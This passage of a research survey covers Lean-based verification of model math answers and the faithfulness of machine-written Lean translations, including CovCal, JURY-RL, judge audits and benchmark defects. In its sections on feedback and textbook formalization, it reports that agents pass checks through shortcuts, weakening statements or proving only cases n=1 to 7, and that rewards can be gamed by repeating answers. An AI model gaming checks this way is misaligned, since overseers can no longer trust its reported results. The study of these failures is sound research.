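CovCal, which Bourigault and colleagues proposed in May 2026, applies to problems with a short final answer. A model solves the problem many times, Lean tries to prove some of the resulting answers, and CovCal either returns a proved answer or abstains. It doesn't treat a failed proof attempt as a judgment on the answer. LeanPRM, by contrast, turns many failed Lean lines into negative training labels, and a good share of those labels appear to be wrong.

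### Earlier answer selection with Lean

The usual way to choose among many attempts is majority voting, which takes the most common answer. *FANS* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2025) adds Lean to the vote. A model translates the question and each candidate answer into a Lean statement, a prover tries to prove it, and the vote then counts only the proved answers. If the winner has too few votes, the system uses the ordinary majority vote instead.

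With Mistral-7B as the solver, this raised accuracy from 33.8% to 36.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems. The gain was about one percentage point with two stronger solvers, whose answers had been ranked by a reward model. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false positives, partly because some translations are trivially true.

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) checks individual reasoning steps instead of final answers. Each step ends in one of four states: no check needed, failed translation, proved, or translated but unproved. A small neural network scores the whole solution from the sequence of states, so a missing proof lowers the solution's score without ruling it out.

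Their data support this choice. A model translated 30,809 of 43,652 steps, about 71%, and a prover proved 81% of the translations. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 40.4% of the translated steps that stayed unproved. A missing proof was therefore some evidence of a wrong answer, but rejecting every solution with an unproved step would have thrown out many correct ones.

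The effect on accuracy was small. When choosing among five solutions by Llama 3.1 on MATH-500, a process reward model alone reached 58.1%, and adding the Lean score raised this to 60.0%. But combining the first reward model with a second ordinary one gave 59.6%, so most of the gain didn't require Lean.

### What CovCal measures

Neither of these systems bounds how often its choice is wrong. To get such a bound, Bourigault and colleagues started from 378 of the MATH-500 problems, leaving out those that need a diagram, ask for a proof, or have an answer that software can't put into a standard form. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved each problem 32 times. Software then grouped equal answers, such as 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4, into classes and gave each class a weight equal to its share of the 32 samples.

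A second 7B model, Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote four Lean statements for each of the four heaviest classes and had one chance to repair statements that didn't compile. Lean then tried a fixed list of automatic tactics, with up to 20 seconds for each script. The result for each class was the best one among its statements.

Lean proved 140 of the 1,403 classes. Another 271 had a statement that compiled but stayed unproved, 251 had only ill-typed statements, and 741 had no usable Lean statement. Most failures therefore happened before the proof search began, and no search timed out.

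Suppose 18 of the 32 samples give 1/2 and 14 give 3/4. Both answers have statements that compile, but Lean proves only the one for 3/4.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Typed coverage | Total weight of the classes with a statement that compiles | 1.00 |
| Proved coverage | Total weight of the classes with a proof | 14/32 ≈ 0.44 |
| Unresolved rival mass | Weight of the heaviest class without a proof | 18/32 ≈ 0.56 |
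| Formal margin | Weight of the heaviest proved class minus the unresolved rival mass | −4/32 = −0.125 |

The negative margin means an unproved answer has more support among the samples than the proved one. If Lean proves two different answers to the same problem, CovCal abstains, because the translation or the grouping of answers is probably wrong.

### How often the proved answer was right

Lean proved at least one answer for 105 of the 378 problems, or 28%. The proved answer with the most weight was right for about 90 of those problems, but its reliability depended strongly on coverage and margin.

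| Measure | Range | Problems with a proof | Proved answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved coverage | below 0.25 | 10 | 20% |
| | 0.25 to 0.50 | 6 | 33% |
| | 0.50 to 0.75 | 4 | 100% |
| | 0.75 or more | 85 | 96% |
| Formal margin | below 0 | 10 | 10% |
| | 0 to 0.25 | 5 | 40% |
| | 0.25 to 0.50 | 5 | 80% |
| | 0.50 or more | 85 | 98% |

Bourigault and colleagues call this drop a coverage cliff. The lowest coverage bin holds 283 problems, but only about ten have a proof, and the proved answer was right on two of those. A 95% confidence interval for two out of ten runs from about 3% to 56%, still far below 96%. The drop is therefore real, but the middle bins are too small to show where it happens.

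A positive margin means the proved answer has more support than every other answer, proved or unproved, so it also wins the majority vote. A rule that requires a positive margin can therefore be used to decide when to trust the vote, but not to correct it. In the ten problems where the answer proved in Lean had less support than an unproved rival, the proved answer was right once. Letting any proof override the vote lowered accuracy on the test problems from 91.0% to 89.1%.

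### Proofs of the wrong statement

One problem in the set has the answer 129. The Lean statement that the pipeline proved for it was:

```
∃ n, n > 125 ∧ n = 129
```

In words, there is a number greater than 125 that equals 129. This is true but irrelevant, because it leaves out the condition that makes 129 the answer. It would still be true with 130 in place of 129.

An automatic check sorted the 314 proved statements into types. About 40% were true arithmetic, 33% were true structural statements, such as claims about divisors or existence, and 23% were trivial identities of the form X = X. One person then read 45 examples chosen from the different types. All six arithmetic statements were faithful, and none of the six structural ones were. Weighting these results by type size gives an estimate that about 43% of all proved statements are faithful.

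This figure is rough because six out of six is compatible with a true rate as low as 54%, and zero out of six with a rate as high as 46%. But the trivial identities alone make up nearly a quarter of the proofs, so the problem is clearly large.

At high margin, the proved answer was right 98% of the time, even though fewer than half of the proofs are faithful. This is probably because the vote was already reliable. It was right 91% of the time overall and more often when the samples agreed strongly. Lean can prove "answer = answer" for any answer, so such a proof adds no evidence, and the answer is as reliable as the agreement among the samples.

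A problem about a triangle inscribed in a parabola shows how the margin helps. The correct side length is 16√3, and 28 of the 32 samples gave that answer, but its Lean translation was ill-typed. One sample gave 16, and Lean proved only that 16 = 16. The margin was −0.84, so CovCal abstained. If the 28 samples had given 16 instead, the same trivial proof would have had a large positive margin, and CovCal would probably have accepted it.

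Two later papers suggest a test for such statements that takes little compute. In *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest*, Feng and Shi (2026) translate the problem into Lean with one candidate answer, then edit the other candidates into the same statement. With eight candidates, this needs about a fifth as many calls to the translator. They select the solver's highest-ranked answer whose statement compiles, without proving it, because a single proof attempt succeeds too rarely. They say this doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

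In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the shared statement and train a prover to handle all the candidates in one call. If a problem has only one answer and Lean accepts two different ones in the same statement, the statement must be unfaithful. In their example, the problem is to find how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The translation required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted both 3 and 6.

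Across the experiments, this test flagged 6.1% of the statements that three open translators wrote. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the translator, it flagged 1.8% of the problems. In one experiment, Lean accepted some answer for 46% of the statements and the test flagged 5.4%, so at least 12% of the statements with a proof were unfaithful. The test should also catch both failures above, since 130 passes as easily as 129, and 17 = 17 as easily as 16 = 16. It can't catch a bad translation that singles out one wrong answer.

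Lean also improved accuracy more in this work. With a very small solver (0.8B parameters), majority voting reached 52.9%, and Lin and colleagues' system, which uses the vote only when no proof succeeds, reached 59.8%. A weak solver leaves more wrong majorities to correct, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger translator than the one in the main CovCal experiment.

### Why Lean's log alone can't certify an answer

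Bourigault and colleagues prove that Lean's log alone cannot certify a single answer as correct while a rival answer is unresolved. In the earlier example, Lean has proved 3/4 and left 1/2 undecided. The right answer could be 3/4, or it could be 1/2 with Lean having failed to prove it, and the log would be identical in both cases. Any rule that uses only the log must return the same answer in both, so it is wrong in one of them. To do better, the system has to resolve the rival, assume it is wrong, use outside information or abstain.

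If the problem has a single answer, a proof of 3/4 rules out 1/2 as long as the Lean statement for 3/4 is faithful. It can't be faithful in the second world, so that world is possible only if the translation can be bad. Resolving the rival would not remove that possibility, since its translation could be bad too. In practice, a usable guarantee has to come from outside Lean, and CovCal gets it from problems whose answers are already known.

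### How the risk guarantee works

CovCal accepts a proved answer if typed coverage, proved coverage and margin each reach a minimum. Bourigault and colleagues fixed five possible minimums for each measure in advance, which gives 125 rules. They aimed for at most 15% of accepted answers to be wrong, with 95% confidence.

To test a rule, they apply it to calibration problems with known answers. Suppose it accepts m of them and k of the accepted answers are wrong. The observed error rate k/m could be low by luck, so they use the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the error rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors in m would be only α. Higher error rates would make the result even less likely. If there are no errors, the bound is

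1 − α^(1/m)

With α = 0.05, a rule that accepts 19 answers without an error has a bound of 14.6%, which meets the target. With 18 answers, the bound narrowly misses the target.

If someone tries all 125 rules on the calibration problems and keeps the best, the winner may simply have been lucky. The first of the two regimes allows for this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% allowance equally among the rules, so α becomes 0.0004. A rule now has to accept 49 answers without an error. But Lean proved an answer for only about 28% of problems, or roughly 42 of the 151 in the calibration set, so no rule could be expected to pass even if every proved answer were right. On 20 random splits of the data, this regime never certified anything.

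The second regime picks a rule on 76 separate development problems and then tests only that rule on the calibration set, with α = 0.05. On one split, the most permissive rule accepted 35 calibration answers, one of which was wrong. The Bonferroni bound on the error rate for this result is 25.7%, while the bound for a single rule chosen in advance would be 12.9%. The second regime certified a rule on 12 of the 20 splits. Those rules accepted answers to about 21% of the test problems, and 93% of those answers were correct.

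The guarantee applies to the average error among accepted answers, not to any particular answer. It doesn't cover problems where CovCal abstains and the user falls back on the vote. It holds only if future problems resemble the calibration problems and the solver, translator and prover stay the same.

Neither regime could certify a 10% error rate on a harder set of 164 problems from the AMC and AIME competitions. Majority voting was right on only 40% of these problems, and Lean proved an answer for about 11% of the test problems. Abstaining is the right behavior here, but these are also the problems on which users most need something better than majority voting.

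### What a different translator changed

Bourigault and colleagues then kept the sampled solutions and replaced the translator with Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model trained to write Lean proofs. The share of problems with a proved answer rose from 28% to 79%. The Bonferroni regime now certified a rule on 17 of the 20 splits, and the other regime did so on all 20. The certified rules accepted answers to about 48% of the test problems, and 98% of those answers were correct.

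A larger version of the same translator, with 32B parameters, did worse, with proofs for 64% of problems. Its statements compiled about as often, but the automatic tactics proved fewer of them. Bourigault and colleagues conclude that specialized training matters more than size. But the 32B model's statements may have been harder to prove because they had more content. Higher coverage doesn't by itself mean better translation, since a translator that always wrote X = X would reach very high coverage. The manual audit covered only the original translator's statements, so the results can't distinguish the two explanations.

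On these problems, a rule that used no Lean had nearly the same accuracy as the best Lean-based rule and answered almost twice as many problems. It accepted an answer only when enough of the samples agreed, which kept 89% of the problems, and it was right on 97% of those. That is about four errors in 135 accepted answers, for which even the strict Bonferroni bound would be about 11%. Majority voting answered every problem and was right on 91%. Bourigault and colleagues acknowledge that voting performs well and present their contribution as an account of when Lean's evidence can be trusted.

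### JURY-RL, which checks the majority answer during training

The majority vote is less reliable as a training reward, because a model can raise that reward by giving the same answer more often, even if the answer is wrong. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to confirm the majority answer before rewarding it, and needs no reference answers.

The model attempts each training problem eight times. One 32B model translates the problem and the most common answer into Lean, up to eight times. A second model checks whether the translation is faithful, and a third tries up to 16 times to prove the translated statement. If a proof succeeds, every attempt that gave that answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

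The harder question is what to do when Lean finds no proof. As in LeanPRM's training, only differences within the group of eight matter, so giving every attempt 0 would teach the model nothing. Rewarding the majority anyway would bring back the original problem. Chen and colleagues use a fallback that they call ResZero. If α is the majority's share of the attempts and c is a small constant, set to 0.01 in the experiments, the rewards are

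- −cα + cα² for an attempt with the majority answer
- α(z − z̄) + cα² for any other attempt

For each minority attempt, z is the share of the other minority attempts that give the same answer, and z̄ is the average of z over all minority attempts. Suppose four attempts say A, three say B and one says C, and Lean can't prove A. Then α is 0.5. Each B attempt agrees with two of the other three minority attempts, so its z is 2/3. The C attempt has a z of 0, and z̄ is 1/2. The rewards are −0.0025 for each A, +0.086 for each B and −0.248 for C, so the total over all eight attempts is zero.

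The missing proof counts only very slightly against A. But B gets a clearly positive reward unchecked, and it will usually be wrong. B must be wrong if A was right and merely unproved, and in roughly 78% to 85% of the groups where A was wrong, none of the eight attempts was right. ResZero therefore probably helps by keeping the model from settling on one answer too early, since it can hardly work by pointing the model to correct answers. The number of different answers per problem stayed high under JURY-RL but soon collapsed under majority voting.

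Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 problems and tested them on nine benchmarks of mathematics, code and general ability. The table gives the average scores.

| Reward during training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Known correct answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Verdicts of a 72B model | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
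| Lean, with ResZero if unproved | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Lean, with zero reward if unproved | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Lean, with majority vote if unproved | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

On average, JURY-RL roughly matched training on known answers and beat majority voting by 0.9 to 2.8 points. But on the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 18.3% after training on known answers and only 13.8% after JURY-RL. JURY-RL made up for this on other tests, mainly one of general knowledge.

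The last row of the table is a reason for caution about all of these gaps. It gives the majority answer a reward of 1 whether or not Lean proves it, which is identical to plain majority voting. Yet the two rows differ by 0.4, 4.4 and 7.3 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the worse result to the reinforcement of unproved majorities, but plain majority voting reinforces them just as much. The difference must come from something else, such as chance variation between training runs or the point at which each run was evaluated. JURY-RL's lead over majority voting is smaller than this difference on two of the three models. The lead appears on all three, which is encouraging, but repeated training runs would be needed to establish its size.

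Measurements of the Lean pipeline itself are more direct evidence. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers Lean accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% of those accepted by the 72B model acting as judge. Lean accepted 88.0% of the correct answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. Lean therefore gave fewer false positives but more false negatives. With one proof attempt instead of 16, it accepted only about 30% of the correct answers, mostly because the prover had stopped too soon.

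About 15% of the accepted answers were still wrong, even though a model had checked each translation. Over 400 training steps with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of problems whose majority answer Lean accepted rose from 53.0% to 70.7%. If the pipeline's precision stayed the same, the share of problems on which a wrong answer earned the full reward rose from about 8% to 11%. The model's validation accuracy kept improving, so these errors did no visible harm during the run. A longer run would better test whether the model learns to favor wrong answers that the translator often turns into provable statements.

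Checking only the majority answer saves a lot of computation and seems to lose little. A correct minority answer went unrewarded on 5% to 9% of problems, and checking the two or three most common answers didn't improve validation accuracy. Even so, at the start of training Lean added about 200 seconds to a 100-second step, while the model judge added 80. The extra time shrinks later because the system stores Lean's verdicts and the model increasingly repeats answers that have already been checked.

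## A study of whether 227 Lean translations say what the textbook says

JURY-RL has a model check each translation for faithfulness, but some wrong answers still get through. CovCal has no such check, and by a rough estimate only 43% of its proved statements are faithful. In *Beyond Compilation*, Ke Zhang and colleagues measured how reliable model judges are by comparing their verdicts with human reviewers' verdicts. In October 2026 they extended the study to two newer translators and found that most of the errors were the judge's.

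### The statements and the acceptance rule

The 227 statements come from four free university textbooks and cover algebra (97), topology (63), real analysis (48) and complex analysis (19). The books contain no formal code, so there are no reference translations to compare with. A single reference wouldn't be enough to judge a translation anyway, because a statement can have several faithful Lean versions. The translator writes only the statement and puts `sorry` in place of the proof.

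The rule accepts a translation if it compiles and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each grade it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Gemini's grade rarely changes the result, since Gemini accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

### How often people agreed with the rule

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues ran Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, on 60 randomly chosen statements. One output went missing, and on the other 59 the rule agreed with the majority of three blinded reviewers 54 times (91.5%). People also checked translations by the team's own agent, GPT-5.2 with access to Lean, a search tool and a smaller translation model.

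| Translator | Rule's verdict | Outputs reviewed | Reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | accepted | 46 | 44 (96%) |
| Aristotle | rejected | 13 | 10 (77%) |
| GPT-5.2 agent | accepted | 70 | 67 (96%) |
| GPT-5.2 agent | compiled but rejected | 67 | 54 (81%) |

The rule rarely accepts a bad translation, but it rejects a fair number of good ones. The 77% for Aristotle also makes the rule look more accurate than it is, because six of the 13 rejected outputs didn't compile, which makes them unfaithful by definition. The reviewers confirmed only four of the other seven as unfaithful.

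The two judges' 91.5% agreement with the reviewers is only slightly better than accepting everything that compiled would have achieved. Of the 59 outputs, 53 compiled, and the reviewers judged 47 of those faithful, so accepting everything that compiled would have agreed with the reviewers on 53 of the 59, one fewer than the judges did. Aristotle makes so few errors that its outputs hardly test a judge. The agent's outputs are a better test, because about 30% of those that compiled were wrong. The audits imply that the two judges' rule was right on about 90% of those, compared with 70% for accepting them all.

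The reviewers also disagreed with one another. On Aristotle's outputs, pairs agreed in 76% to 91% of cases, so the rule matched the majority about as well as reviewers matched each other. If all three reviewers had to accept, the confirmed share of Aristotle's acceptances would fall from 96% to 73%. Two of the three reviewers were on the research team.

### A translation that compiles but is wrong

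One exercise asks for a proof that a nonempty set G of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if G is closed under products and inverses. The usual proof takes any matrix A in G and multiplies it by A⁻¹, which is also in G. The agent's Lean version assumes that AB is in G whenever A and B are, and that A⁻¹ is in G whenever A is. It concludes that the identity is in G.

This translation looks word-for-word, but it loses the textbook's intended condition that G is a group of invertible matrices. A function in Lean must return a value for every input, and Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix. Suppose G contains only the zero matrix. The matrix's product with itself and its "inverse" are both zero, so every assumption holds. The identity isn't in G, however, so the Lean statement is false.

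Gemini gave this translation 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6. The three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. To see the error, a reader has to know a Mathlib convention that doesn't appear in the statement.

Other errors are visible in the code. One theorem gives two conditions for a function g to have a logarithm. The second is that g must turn every loop in its domain into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version requires only that, for every loop, some shrinkable loop exists. A loop that stays at a single point always qualifies, so every g meets the condition.

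### What Lean's feedback does to a translator

The agent produced compiling translations for 198 of the 227 statements (87.2%), but the rule accepted only 131 (57.7%), a gap of 29.5 percentage points. Reviewers read the 67 rejected translations and concluded that 54 had translation errors (23.8 points) and 13 were faithful translations that the judges had wrongly rejected (5.7 points).

Most of the gap between compiling and passing the rule appeared when the agent could read Lean's error messages. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 passed the rule. With Lean's feedback alone, 203 compiled and 127 passed. The feedback clearly helped, but the number of translations that compiled and failed the rule rose from 9 to 76.

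This is probably partly because the agent stops as soon as Lean first reports a pass. It is also instructed to check faithfulness, but nothing enforces this. If one phrase keeps causing an error, the agent can finish quickly by replacing it with something simpler. Runs of one or two steps passed the rule 83% of the time, while runs of 19 to 24 steps passed only 11.5% of the time. Hard statements also take more steps, so run length may not be the cause, but it is a useful warning sign.

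Seven other systems translated each statement in a single attempt. No one had graded their outputs by hand, so Claude Opus 5.5 classified each rejection with the help of Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the classification. On 69 rejections with human labels, this procedure found 47 of 57 translation errors and cleared 8 of the 12 translations labeled faithful. It flagged the other four, and Lean confirmed that two of them contained real errors that the human majority had missed. One of the two had dropped the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement is false. For six of the seven systems, the procedure attributed at least 78% of the rejections to translation errors.

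### When the translators improved and the judge didn't

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate the same statements without tools. GPT-5.2 was the only judge this time. This makes little difference, because removing Gemini as a judge changes at most three verdicts for any of the earlier systems.

| Translator | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected | Translation errors among the rejected |
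|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no tools | 54 | 45 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 agent | 198 | 131 | 67 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no tools | 214 | 189 | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no tools | 218 | 189 | 29 | 3 |

Only 4 of the 54 rejections were due to translation errors. The review attributed 32 to the judge, 11 to defects in the textbook statements, and 7 to both.

The judge doesn't have to get worse for this to happen. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 60 of 200 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 54 of those along with 14 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are real errors. If only 2 of the 200 are unfaithful, it rejects about 2 of those and 20 faithful ones, and the share falls to 8%. In general, the share is

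e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

where e is the share of translations that are unfaithful, m is the rate at which the judge accepts unfaithful ones, and f is the rate at which it rejects faithful ones. As e approaches zero, so does the result, unless f also falls.

These results call for some caution because Opus 5.5 reviewed its own translations and the procedure misses about one error in six. Even if a flag from either reviewer counts as an error, the total is only 8 of 54. A larger uncertainty is that nobody reviewed the translations GPT-5.2 accepted. If those are as reliable as in the earlier audits, roughly 90% of each new model's translations are faithful, rather than the 83% that GPT-5.2 accepted. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

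Simple changes to the judge helped little. Counting a rejection only if Claude Sonnet 5 also rejected the translation still caught all four errors, but it also kept 29 of the other 49 rejections that Sonnet graded. GPT-5.2 had rejected 16 older translations that people had judged faithful. When it graded them again, it accepted the same 8 with the relevant Mathlib definitions as without them. When it graded the new models' rejected outputs five more times, most of the mistaken rejections stood, so they weren't just random variation. A team that uses such a judge to reward an already strong translator would mostly penalize it for unusual but correct wording.

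### Proving that two translations are equivalent

Models did the review that found the judge at fault, but Lean could check part of it independently. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 had accepted a translation from one of the two new models and rejected an essentially identical one from the other. Claude agents tried to prove in Lean that the two versions were equivalent, meaning that each implies the other, and succeeded in nine cases. GPT-5.2 had given one pair grades of 10 and 2 even though the two texts were identical.

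The judge, GPT-5.2, went wrong on another pair of translations. The textbook says that two continuous functions from X to Y are equal if they agree on a dense subset and X is a Hausdorff space, which is a space whose points can be separated from one another. This is an error, because the condition should be on Y. Both models translated the statement faithfully, including the error. GPT-5.2 gave one translation a 10 and the other a 4, and its stated reason for the 4 was that the condition was on the wrong space.

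Equivalence alone is weak evidence that two theorems mean the same thing, because any two true theorems imply each other. For example, "There are infinitely many primes" implies every other theorem in Mathlib. The checker therefore required the proof of each direction to use its hypothesis. A proof could still mention the hypothesis without needing it, but the nine accepted proofs work by unfolding definitions or by matching hypotheses and conclusions directly, which is much better evidence.

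Such a proof shows that the two grades are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. For four rejected translations, Lean also proved equivalence to a version that human reviewers had accepted, which suggests the rejection was wrong. In four cases Lean refuted the judge's stated reason. In one of them, the statement was that two permutations generate all permutations of three objects, and GPT-5.2 objected that the translation had used the inverse of the second permutation. Lean confirmed that it hadn't. Using the inverse wouldn't have mattered anyway, since a permutation and its inverse generate the same group.

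Zhang and colleagues also compared 183 pairs of accepted translations using BEq, an automatic equivalence checker with the same requirement about hypotheses. It proved 113 pairs equivalent and left the other 70 unresolved.

### Testing a statement by its consequences

Equivalence checking needs a second translation that someone already trusts. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh try to check translations without one. They propose that two statements mean the same thing if they have the same consequences and follow from the same assumptions.

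A model reads the informal theorem and writes probes, which are test statements, each paired with a prediction of whether the theorem implies it. A second model translates the probes into Lean. Lean then tries for up to 30 seconds to determine how each probe relates to the candidate translation. The candidate's score is the weighted share of probes that turn out as predicted. Mohammad and Sheikh accept candidates that score at least 0.93, reject those below 0.78 and send the rest to a person.

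A function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. One candidate translation of this theorem left out the word "closed", which implies that 1/x is uniformly continuous between 0 and 1. That is false, so a probe about 1/x exposes the error. To get probes like this, the system alters copies of the theorem, for example by dropping a hypothesis, and asks a model for statements that distinguish each copy from the original.

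They tested the method on DriftBench, their own set of 2,183 pairs of informal and Lean statements. The published breakdown by type adds up to only 2,132. With the false-alarm rate at 3.0%, the method detected 89.6% of the unfaithful statements. A model judge detected 63.3% at the same false-alarm rate. Flagging every statement that Lean couldn't prove detected 41.2%.

These figures probably overstate the method's performance, because fixed rules created the errors in DriftBench and the probes target the same four kinds of error. But the method also did better than the model judge on a separate, more realistic set of 384 translations, all written by a model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the method scored 0.77 against experts and the model judge scored 0.58, while two experts scored 0.81 with each other.

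The method also has trouble catching mistranslations that are true. The mistranslation of the extreme value theorem with its quantifiers swapped, for example, is trivially true. Everything that follows from the real theorem is also true, so in Lean's logic the trivial version implies it too. With enough time, a prover would get the same result for both versions on every probe. The method can tell them apart only when the 30-second limit stops Lean from finding a proof, and that failure may reflect the difficulty of the proof rather than a difference in meaning. False translations are easier to catch because they imply things that the theorem doesn't, so how well the method works depends on how many mistranslations are true.

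One of their examples suggests that the probes can also miss false statements. The theorem is that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. The candidate replaced groups with monoids, which are like groups except that their elements may lack inverses. No probe detected the change, and Mohammad and Sheikh treat it as a difference of convention that proofs can't reveal. But the monoid version is false. One counterexample is the map from the whole numbers (0 upward) under addition to the set {0, 1} under maximum that sends 0 to 0 and every other number to 1. Only 0 goes to the identity, but the map isn't injective because 1 and 2 both go to 1. A probe about this map would have exposed the error.

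### Defects in published benchmarks

Unfaithful statements do more damage once other people test or train models on them. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems including duplicates, which produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 have a machine-checkable certificate of a defect, such as a counterexample or a set of assumptions that can't all hold.

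The larger number counts possible errors that still need checking. Many findings concern arithmetic that Lean defines in unexpected ways. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A statement that uses subtraction is sound if its other assumptions rule out a negative result, but the checks can't always detect this. Half of the 398 certified defects come from one benchmark, ProverBench, which introduces claims as axioms, so a prover can "prove" a claim by citing its axiom.

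A CombiBench problem about the smallest period of a sequence had a subtler defect. Its Lean version assumed that no number smaller than N was a period, but under the Lean definition, 0 is always a period. The assumption could therefore never hold, so any conclusion followed from it.

Defective statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems whose original statements were unprovable. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In ProofNet, another of the benchmarks, many defects had made problems too easy, and fixing them lowered the pass rates. The two effects can partly cancel, so a prover's overall score can look plausible even when the statements are defective.

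Auditors also make mistakes. One of the paper's examples is a theorem about linear maps whose Lean version omits the assumption that a vector space has finite dimension. The theorem holds in every dimension because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, so the Lean version is a sound generalization, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the assumption is needed. They also tried models as auditors. On 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labeled defects, but only 24% of its reports were correct.

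A prover can help find unfaithful statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors. Reviewers who know Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution, but the project has still had to fix 291 unfaithful statements. The maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, DeepMind's prover, on the collection, and the proofs and disproofs it finds mostly reveal bad translations, so an unexpectedly easy proof of an open problem is a good reason to reread the statement.

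*OpenFrontiers* (2026) applies this idea in its review of 200 statements. One AI reviewer compares each clause with the source, while another looks for an easy proof or disproof that exploits a loophole. Twenty-two statements needed repairs.

### A textbook formalization that passed the kernel

In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent translate into Lean a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject that Mathlib barely covers. The agent fully formalized 84 of the book's 175 statements. They report no remaining `sorry` and no added axioms, although their coverage count includes another 12 statements with unfinished proofs.

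A model then checked whether 95 of the Lean statements implied their textbook counterparts, and vice versa. A Lean statement could be stronger than the textbook's but not weaker. The model classified 40 of the 95 (42%) as divergent.

Some of these statements cover only part of the original. One definition in the book introduces three quantities, and the Lean version defines one. Other statements add assumptions that make the theorem easier to prove. The clearest case is Theorem 550A, a result about n × n matrices for every n. The agent proved seven theorems, one for each n from 1 to 7. The kernel correctly accepted all seven, but they don't prove the result for n greater than 7.

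Two of the researchers regraded 20 verdicts. They agreed with all ten acceptances and eight of the ten rejections. In both disputed cases, the judge had misunderstood a Mathlib convention. For example, the book calls a matrix stable if some constant bounds all its powers, and the Lean definition takes that constant as an input. The judge read this as an extra assumption. If 80% of all 40 rejections are right, the true rate of divergence is about a third, but ten regraded rejections are too few to estimate this precisely.

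A second check suggests that the verdicts on individual statements are fairly noisy. One model translated the Lean back into English without seeing the book, and another compared the result with the book's statement. This check flagged a similar share of translations as diverging, 40%, but agreed with the first check on only 73% of statements. Two checks that each flagged about 40% at random would agree on 52%.

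The first check gave lower rates of divergence for two earlier projects, 18% for RepoProver and 25% for M2F. RepoProver worked on algebraic combinatorics, which Mathlib covers better, and this may partly explain its lower rate. The M2F figure is less informative because the check compared nearly all of M2F's statements with its own descriptions of the theorems rather than with the book.

### Erdős Problem 124

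In late November 2025, Aristotle proved a Lean version of Problem 124 from a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem had been open for about 30 years. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, commented in the discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025) that the proof was correct but settled the easier of two versions. Erdős had posed the easier version in two 1997 problem collections. The harder one, from a 1996 paper, appeared to remain unsolved.

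Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the question.

The main mismatch was between the 1997 wording and the question Erdős probably meant, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues seem to put the error in the wrong place when they call the case a misformalization. Boris Alexeev, the mathematician who ran Aristotle on the problem, believed that the Lean version faithfully expressed a slightly stronger form of the question on the website. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement did at first contain an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof didn't rely on it. Even a perfect judge of translations would have missed the main mismatch, because it would have compared the Lean with the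 1997 wording. Bloom noticed it because he knew the history of the problem.

The same issue came up when a DeepMind agent attempted 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the nine statements came from seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. For one of the other three, the result depended on which meaning of "density" Erdős intended. For another, the agent settled two of three parts, and for the last it settled only a variant.

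For their own benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the intended question before any model attempted it. Where Erdős's wording allowed several readings, Bloom chose the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, usually the hardest one. A submission must prove or disprove exactly that statement. Similarly, *Formal Conjectures* already contained a Lean statement of the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomial maps, when a counterexample was announced. The formal proof that confirmed the counterexample therefore had to address a statement written before anyone knew the answer.

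## FaithSieve, which uses Lean on single steps to find a proof's first error

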